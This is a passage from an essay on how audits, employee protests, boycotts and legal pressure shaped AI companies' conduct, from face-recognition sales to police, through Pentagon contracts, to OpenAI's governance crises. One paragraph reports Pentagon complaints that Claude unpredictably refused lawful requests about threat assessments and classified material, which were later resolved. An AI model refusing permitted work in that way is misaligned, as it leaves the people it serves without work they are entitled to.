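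The audits also had side effects. To get more varied training data, IBM collected photos of faces from Flickr, though the people in them had never agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its publicly available service, and Kairos put its products behind an expensive paywall after the follow-up. These steps kept some developers away from flawed software, but they also made further audits harder. A company can escape publicity by making its product harder to test, which lowers p without reducing any harm.

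Raji and colleagues also questioned whether companies should improve gender classification at all, since software that sorts everyone into male or female excludes some transgender and non-binary people no matter how accurate it becomes. An audit of how well a product works can distract from whether companies should sell it.

### The halt on police sales

In June 2020 the companies went further and restricted sales of the technology. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd on 25 May, and protests against police racism had spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, and on 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until a national law regulated it.

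The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. More than two years had passed since Gender Shades, and Amazon had spent much of that time defending sales to police. Yet the audits probably influenced what the companies chose to give up. When the protests began, critics already had a specific product to object to and published figures to support them. Maria De-Arteaga, a researcher on AI ethics, told Quartz (*Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program*, 2020) that the work of Gebru, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji had "started this conversation". Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. VentureBeat reported that the American Civil Liberties Union had added to the pressure in 2018 with a test in which Amazon's Rekognition wrongly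 matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots.

The halts are a better test of concern for third parties than the accuracy fixes were, because the customers were the police and the people at risk were those whom officers might wrongly arrest. No federal law required the companies to stop, but IBM had withdrawn face recognition from its public service nine months earlier, and Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police. Amazon did have police customers and gave up the most, though probably very little compared with its total revenue. Clearview AI, which depends on police business, kept selling.

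The three promises have since diverged:

- Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 "until further notice" and has announced no end to it. The ban covers police use of face matching in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. Other law enforcement work can continue, and in early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition.
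- Microsoft wrote its ban on American police into the terms of its face service. In 2022 it also began to withdraw the features that guess a person's gender, age and emotions, including the one that Gender Shades had tested. Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft said it was waiting for.
- IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British Home Office in 2023 for a biometric system that includes face matching. It maintained that this was consistent with its promise, because the system was not "general-purpose".

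## Military contracts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

Amazon could stop selling face matching to the police at little risk, because police departments had few ways to punish it. The Pentagon has stronger ways to punish a supplier, and in 2026 it used one against Anthropic. Google's employees persuaded the company to leave a military project in 2018 but failed to stop a much broader agreement in 2026.

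### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran out in March 2019. It also published AI principles, promising not to build weapons or other technology meant mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some required certifications.

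Google decided to leave Maven within about three months of the news. No law required it to, and outsiders could check that it had left, so Maven is one of the clearest cases of employees changing an AI company's conduct. Leaving was also cheap, because the contract was worth only a few million dollars. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites reporting that AI specialists with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so the contract was worth roughly a year's pay for ten of them. However, Google also gave up the chance of larger military contracts later.

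Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over Maven after Google left. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the military has since used Maven to select targets in the Iran conflict, with support from Anthropic's Claude.

### Shared culture and scarce skills

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, looked for reasons why AI workers had won disputes like this one. He borrowed two frameworks from social science.

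One treats AI researchers as an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who have recognised authority on a subject and share both beliefs about how it works and a policy aim. Such experts persuade decision-makers most easily under five conditions:

- The issue is new, uncertain and prominent.
- They have access to the people who decide.
- They can point to data that others respect.
- They act early, before the terms of the debate are fixed.
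- They are more united than their opponents.

Reputational pressure can work between colleagues. In April 2018, fifty researchers refused to collaborate with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The institute soon said it would not work on such weapons.

The other framework is bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can make the other lose by refusing to agree. AI companies' products need constant maintenance, so managers cannot simply wait out a dispute with staff. Replacements were hard to find in 2020, and companies that sold to the public had to worry about their image. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Employees' position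 was weaker because they lacked unions and non-disclosure agreements stopped many of them from speaking publicly.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, accepted much of this at the time. In a 2019 remark that opens Belfield's paper, he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and told them they had a lot of power individually.

Belfield was less sure that this would last. Universities were training more AI specialists, which could make each one easier to replace unless demand grew as fast. A larger workforce that had not spent years at the same small conferences might also be less united. Both worries were reasonable, and Google's later contracts provide a partial test of them.

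### Google's return to defence work

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the change, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". He told an interviewer that year that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision, but Google did not reverse it.

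The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google had made it under pressure and could withdraw it by editing a web page, because no contract or law bound the company to it. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had opened a platform based on Gemini to all its personnel. In March 2026 Google added AI agents that about three million of them could use for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets.

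Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build software that would let commanders steer drone swarms by voice. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records of an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The withdrawal became public only in April, so a public outcry cannot have caused it. The reviewers may have wanted to avoid one, or they may have thought the project was wrong.

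### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was also an early supplier to the military. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026). That September the Pentagon began to insist that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) summarises a court petition in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

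Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept his terms. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to them. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 4 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label, normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, stops defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

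Concern for its reputation may have made Anthropic more willing to refuse. It had recruited staff and won customers by presenting itself as the careful developer, and giving in would have publicly disappointed both groups. About 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting its position. But Amodei also said that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and he may have refused for that reason whatever anyone else thought. Anthropic did drop another commitment that month, its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

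The financial cost is disputed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* (2026) reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to its share prospectus. But the designation also affects private companies that work for the Pentagon, and CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it lost billions of dollars in business. That is the company's own estimate in a lawsuit where a larger loss helps its argument.

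Anthropic's total sales still grew quickly. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Together these figures imply that revenue more than doubled just after the designation, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but the refusal clearly did not cripple its business.

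### The Pentagon's case and the court rulings

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained its position on CNBC in November 2026, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so software they cannot use for that purpose is a supply chain risk. The restrictions he described are broader than the two Anthropic says it kept.

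A second complaint was that officers could not predict when Claude would refuse a lawful order. Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to the court record as described in PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that favours the Pentagon. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, which suggests that officers trusted it for some tasks. But as they relied on it more, they had more to lose if Anthropic changed what Claude would do.

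Supporters of defence work also argue that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not a software supplier that decides which lawful missions to support. When Microsoft employees objected to an army contract in 2019, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University, surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 report and found that about three quarters felt positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon.

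This argument is weaker where the law has not kept up with AI. American agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers, and a promise to follow the law would not stop them from feeding it to an AI system. Legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this could amount to mass surveillance. Anthropic's critics can reply that Congress should close the gap, and that companies should lobby for a new law instead of writing their own limits into contracts.

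Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under one of them, which defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. She also found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

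On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The law in that case covers anyone who could "manipulate" the technology. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

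Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Until the court rules, other developers have to expect that they could lose far more than one contract if they refuse the Pentagon's terms.

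### OpenAI's deal and the boycott

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and it named three of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed all lawful uses, and the extract OpenAI published relied mostly on existing law. The extract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and barred the models from independently directing weapons only where law or policy already required human control.

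Employees objected, customers called for a boycott, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March he published new contract wording. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covered tracking people with commercially purchased data, which critics had identified as a loophole. Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further change to the contract. The new wording did not tighten the limit on weapons.

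The outcry probably caused the change, given the apology and the timing, three days after the announcement. The change altered a contract, so it went beyond a statement of principle. But outsiders cannot check how the military uses the models on a classified network, and OpenAI has published only part of the agreement. The Pentagon may also have readily agreed to the change if, as its officials maintained, it had no plans for such surveillance.

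Estimates of the boycott's size come mainly from app data. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Organisers of the boycott claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but they counted people who had shared a message or signed a pledge as well as those who had cancelled.

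These figures show a strong reaction over one weekend, but not how much money OpenAI lost, because deleting a free app costs the company little and does not cancel a paid subscription. Claude was also already becoming more popular before the dispute. By the third quarter Anthropic was struggling compared with OpenAI, according to thezvi, who thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and were impressed by OpenAI's. Some people may have left ChatGPT for good, but too few to stop OpenAI from regaining ground within six months.

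OpenAI therefore amended the contract before anyone could know whether the boycott would last. It may have worried more about its own staff, or about the weekend's losses continuing.

### Google's classified contract

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 20 were directors or vice presidents, and about a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees thought such terms would be unenforceable because Google could not see what the Pentagon did with Gemini on a network cut off from the internet.

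Within about a day, news outlets reported that Google had signed. The contract allows Gemini to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Under its terms, the model "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight", but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the wording means such uses would be unwelcome but not a breach of contract. Google also agreed to help adjust the model's safety filters when the government asks.

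| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (no deal) | Demanded a binding ban | Demanded a binding ban | Would have kept its restrictions |
| OpenAI | Contract bars intentional domestic surveillance, after the amendment | Barred where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says it keeps full control |
| Google | Contract says the model "should not be used" for it | Same wording, unless there is "appropriate human oversight" | Google must help adjust them on request |

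Google's terms were the weakest of the three, but they caused less public anger than OpenAI's. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter, and that management seemed to hope people had moved on. OpenAI had signed on the day its rival was punished, which made its deal look disloyal as well as permissive. By the time Google signed, the same terms were becoming normal in the industry.

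### Why 600 signatures did less than 4,000

The letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures, but Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to. According to Nolan's Fortune article, the employees had less influence than in 2018 mainly because layoffs had made tech workers easier to ignore, Google had made it harder for staff to organise, and rival companies had already signed.

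The effect of layoffs fits Belfield's worry about bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, said that cost-cutting had weakened employees and that managers hoped AI might replace some of them. But ordinary engineers probably lost more bargaining power than leading researchers did. In 2025 Meta was offering a few researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, so top talent was still extremely scarce. Google could have been worried even in 2026 if several such researchers had threatened to resign together, but there is no public sign that they did.

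Restrictions on internal discussion weakened the shared culture. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan. It also never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the new contract. Employees who might have objected would have had trouble finding each other, so the smaller number of signatures doesn't prove that fewer people cared. Still, the share of employees who signed fell from nearly 5% of about 85,000 at Google's parent company in early 2018 to about 0.5% of roughly 190,000 by 2026. This was partly because the organizers of the 2026 letter had much less time to collect names.

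Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also thinks that resistance to military work has declined, though she relied on a few reports and did not measure opinion. If she is right, some employees may have come to share Hassabis's view that a more dangerous world requires companies to work with governments.

Belfield had described employees as one of three parties, with managers and the government, that all had to agree before leading AI companies would do military work. By April 2026 the Pentagon could use models from OpenAI or xAI instead of Google's, so Google's staff could still keep Google out of military work by refusing, but could no longer keep such AI out of the military. That made the letter easier for managers to dismiss, and some employees may have seen less point in signing.

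The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably mattered more than any of these. Dropping Maven had cost Google a few million dollars in immediate revenue. If Google had refused military work in 2026, it could have lost a share of a fast-growing market and perhaps received a supply-chain designation, which would have affected its business with every defence contractor. C in the condition p × L > C was therefore much larger than in 2018. Even if employees had been as united and as hard to replace as they were then, they might have failed to change the company's decision.

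The evidence therefore supports Belfield's doubts about unity more clearly than his doubts about scarcity. It also shows that his frameworks, which focus on employees and managers, need to account for a government that can punish the company for giving in to its staff.

### One researcher's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months trying to prevent the deal and left after Google signed it. His published account is a rare description of how such pressure works inside a company. He describes first-hand what he wrote and whom he asked, but mostly leaves out what people told him in private, so readers cannot check his judgement of their motives.

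Turner first tried to end a different contract. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to federal immigration agencies after their officers killed at least two people in January 2026. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, to say that history would judge the technology industry by its part in these events, but none of them replied.

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, Turner was at a conference in Paris on safe and ethical AI. He asked two prominent scientists to speak out. Yoshua Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for about a decade, told the audience that the association behind the conference would probably poll its members about a statement, if time allowed. The poll never happened. According to Turner, the association's director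 later said there had been too little time before the deadline and that Anthropic's refusal had made a statement unnecessary.

Turner then focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, because he thought the company would fear losing one irreplaceable person more than a hundred ordinary researchers. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that lacked limits. Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance, and in March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which few executives at rival companies would have done. The *New York Times* reported that month that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because of the brief and partly because they remembered Maven. The 2018 Maven protest therefore still affected Google's reputation with the military eight years later, but at most it delayed the deal.

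Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. It would have allowed many military uses, including missile defence. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Turner concludes that Dean did not threaten to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding limit. This is a guess, as Dean may have argued hard and lost, or decided he could achieve more by staying.

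Hassabis has defended staying in general terms. He told a biographer that he had tried and failed to win formal independence for DeepMind, and now put more trust in having a seat at the table. Turner replies that this produced no binding limit in the most important military contract Google had signed. The drone contest is some evidence for Hassabis, because an internal review seems to have stopped that project. Nobody outside Google knows what else such reviews have stopped, or whether the contract's limits would have been even weaker without people like Hassabis and Dean.

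The scientists Turner approached had all taken public positions on AI's dangers, so they had reputations for principle to protect. Staying silent about one company's contract probably seemed to carry little risk, while speaking up could have damaged their relationships with colleagues or the government. People can win respect by joining a general campaign against autonomous weapons without having to oppose a particular employer or official.

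### Whether resignations remove the people who care most

The employees most willing to resign over a contract are probably those who care most about what the company does. If they leave, managers may face less opposition to the next contract. Suppose that in a team of 100 people, ten would resign over military work and another 30 would sign a letter but stay. The first protest has 40 supporters, ten of whom can credibly threaten to leave. After those ten leave, the next letter may still have 30 signatures, but managers know they can ignore it without losing anyone. If the replacements joined knowing about the military work, the number of signatures will also fall over time.

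At Google, resignations were too rare to have had much direct effect. At least 12 people left over Maven, about 0.3% of those who signed the petition. Turner knew of only one other person who left over the 2026 deal, a director responsible for Android security. Google's parent company has more than doubled its staff since 2018, so hiring has probably changed opinion inside the company far more than resignations have. No published study compares the views of people who left with the views of people who stayed or joined later.

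Resignations can also move worried employees from one developer to another. An engineer who leaves Google over military contracts may join Anthropic, which would make Anthropic's staff more likely to object to such contracts and Google's less likely. The industry would employ as many worried people as before, but they would have little influence at the companies that worried them most. Turner, however, wrote that he was unemployed after leaving.

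But if nobody ever resigned, managers would have no reason to take threats to resign seriously. People who leave can also keep up the pressure from outside if they are free to talk, as Laura Nolan was still doing eight years after Maven. Belfield noted that the non-disclosure agreements common at tech companies could restrict employees even after they had left.

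## OpenAI's board, exit contracts and nonprofit control, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, about 750 OpenAI employees signed a demand for the return of the chief executive, whom the board had dismissed for misleading it. They were not asking for more caution. The directors gave in within five days, whereas Google's managers could ignore about 1,000 signatures in 2026. Later pressure on OpenAI came from its critics. The company dropped a threat in its exit contracts less than a week after a journalist exposed it in May 2024. A year later it abandoned a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, after campaigners and two state attorneys general had objected.

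### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began as a charity whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the charity's board, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, before their own financial interests. OpenAI capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap belonged to the charity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) recounts that Altman listed these safeguards to Congress in May 2023 and testified that the "unusual structure" kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

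The board could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of investors or staff. In November 2023 it had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who held no shares in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, the policy researcher at Georgetown.

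David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He was a paid expert for one side in a lawsuit, but a law firm that OpenAI's next board hired to review Altman's removal also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. The firm added that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him.

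### Five days in November 2023

Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor, brought against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The court dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so no court has confirmed or rejected the witnesses' sworn accounts.

Sutskever had written a report on Altman at the request of other directors. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment bad for the safe development of AGI. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Toner gave similar reasons and added that Altman had resisted the board's oversight. All four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss him.

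On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning, although Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In court he called the dismissal "amateur city" and complained that the directors never gave him a specific reason (Financial Times, *the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'*). He did agree that a lack of candour would be grounds to fire a chief executive.

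Even Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as the second interim chief executive that Sunday, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Meanwhile, McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to resign and follow them. Sutskever signed it too. By Wednesday the board had agreed to bring Altman back.

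### Why the directors gave way

Microsoft's offer to hire every employee made their threat to quit believable. An engineer who quits alone gives up a salary, colleagues and perhaps valuable shares, but the offer made signing the letter much less risky. Each new signature also made staying less attractive, because without most of its researchers OpenAI would soon have little to work on and its shares might be worthless. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

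The signatures are a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Employees like her were threatening to move to Microsoft while hoping they would not have to, and the directors could not know how many would have gone.

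Microsoft could also have made good use of OpenAI's employees. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so researchers who moved could have continued much the same work. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft began preparing to take on OpenAI's staff almost immediately after Altman's dismissal. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella feared that employees would leave en masse, harming both companies, and he helped to choose the new board after Altman returned.

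This weakened the board's last resort, which was to let the company collapse. Toner had reportedly told OpenAI's executives that a collapse could be consistent with the company's mission. That argument works if a collapse stops dangerous research or leaves it to somebody more careful. But the staff would have gone to Microsoft, whose management, Nadella testified, is responsible to shareholders. The independent directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which might have kept the research under people who shared their concerns. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea.

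Sutskever said he had changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He also thought the directors had rushed the process, lacked experience and received poor legal advice. These failings probably mattered. If the board had published the evidence in his report on the first day, some employees might have hesitated, and Shear would have had something to show them. But the directors would still have faced a supplier and investor that was ready to hire everyone who left.

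The effect of public opinion is harder to isolate, because the most intense pressure came from people with a direct stake in the company. The board's silence let Altman's supporters describe the events first. To outsiders, it looked as if four little-known directors had removed the head of the company behind ChatGPT without explanation. This impression probably made it easier for employees to side with Altman and for Microsoft to intervene, but no one has measured how much.

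Most of OpenAI's audiences saw the careful decision as the embarrassing one. Staff and customers punished directors who thought they were protecting the mission, although people who expect reputational pressure to make AI companies safer sometimes assume that these groups will punish recklessness. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the pair's experience in safety.

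### The exit contracts

OpenAI employees earn much of their pay in equity that vests (becomes theirs) over several years. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars, according to Kelsey Piper's reporting, quoted in Willison (2024).

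The secrecy clause shielded the rest of the contract from scrutiny, because former staff who had signed could not warn applicants and journalists had little to investigate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the right to explain why he left, unlike Rotblat, who was ordered to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. Others began to talk after Kokotajlo explained his reasons.

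The story came out just after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, had resigned. Events then moved quickly:

- **Friday 17 May 2024.** Vox, a news site, published Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, with the first description of the terms.
- **Saturday 18 May.** Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that a provision about cancelling equity had been in the exit documents, called himself "genuinely embarrassed" and said he had not known about it. He added that the company was already changing the documents.
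- **Wednesday 22 May.** Piper published a second article, based on the documents themselves. They gave the company broad power over former employees' equity, and some carried Altman's signature. OpenAI had given some departing staff only a week to decide whether to sign.
- **Thursday 23 May.** OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism and told current staff about the change, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

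Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but an apology that depended on his ignorance became much less convincing once reporters could show his signature. The next day, the company went further than his Saturday promise to leave former employees' equity alone, and freed most of them to criticise it.

### Why OpenAI yielded within six days

OpenAI gave up very little by making the change, so C was close to zero in the condition p × L > C. If the company had never used the threat, as Altman maintained, dropping it did not lose the company money, delay a product or help a competitor.

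Piper already had the contracts, so OpenAI could not dispute what it had asked people to sign, though it could still dispute what Altman knew.

The possible loss, L, fell on the group the company most needed to keep happy. Every current employee and every researcher with a competing job offer could see that their own pay might one day depend on keeping quiet. As in the corporate fraud cases, those who felt cheated dealt directly with the company, so the episode provides little evidence about third-party harm. The employees were protecting their own savings, although the public also had an interest in hearing what they knew.

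After the release, more former staff could speak freely, which was the remaining disadvantage for OpenAI. The following April, nine of them signed an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. Some might have signed anyway, but the threat to their equity would have made it much harder to ask them. The release was also difficult to reverse, because OpenAI had put it in writing to the people concerned. Some risks of speaking out remained, since employees can still lose their jobs or face claims over confidential information. Lawmakers later added whistleblower protection to some AI statutes.

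### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business. The nonprofit would keep a minority of the shares and pay for charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

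OpenAI wanted to restructure largely because it needed much more money. It acknowledged in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that its unusual governance had deterred some investors. There were also credible reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on removing the cap on profits. This need for money also made the plan vulnerable to anyone who could delay it.

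Charities have no owners who can sue when directors neglect the mission, so American states give that role to their attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's restructuring plan had leaked, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta had authority over charitable assets in his state, where OpenAI is based.

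Campaigners appealed to these officials as well as the company. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to a genuinely independent nonprofit (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI*, 2025). Later that month more than 30 experts and former employees sent both attorneys general a letter under the name Not For Private Gain (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 23 April 2025).

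They used OpenAI's own words to argue that building AGI was only one way of pursuing the charity's purpose. Brockman had once said that the goal was for AGI to go well, whoever built it. They said the nonprofit's board had a legal duty to put that purpose first, even if the company never made a profit. Under the new plan, shareholders could sue directors for neglecting profits, but nobody could sue on the public's behalf. They also asked why the safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

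On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The rest of the restructuring, including the end of the profit cap, would go ahead, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A week later the campaigners replied that this might be a step in the right direction, but that they needed the details.

### Who changed OpenAI's mind

OpenAI (2025) attributed its decision to conversations with "civic leaders" and discussions with the two attorneys general. The Delaware account describes "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither source is neutral, since Jennings had an achievement to publicize and OpenAI still needed the attorneys general's approval. However, the accounts agree that both attorneys general were involved.

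The campaigners could not have blocked the plan themselves, and the dates also fit legal pressure better than reputational pressure. Jennings had been reviewing the plan for half a year before the open letters, with outside lawyers and the financial advisers Moelis & Company. The May announcement came 12 days after the second letter became public, but OpenAI was negotiating with two governments and probably had its fallback ready before the letter appeared.

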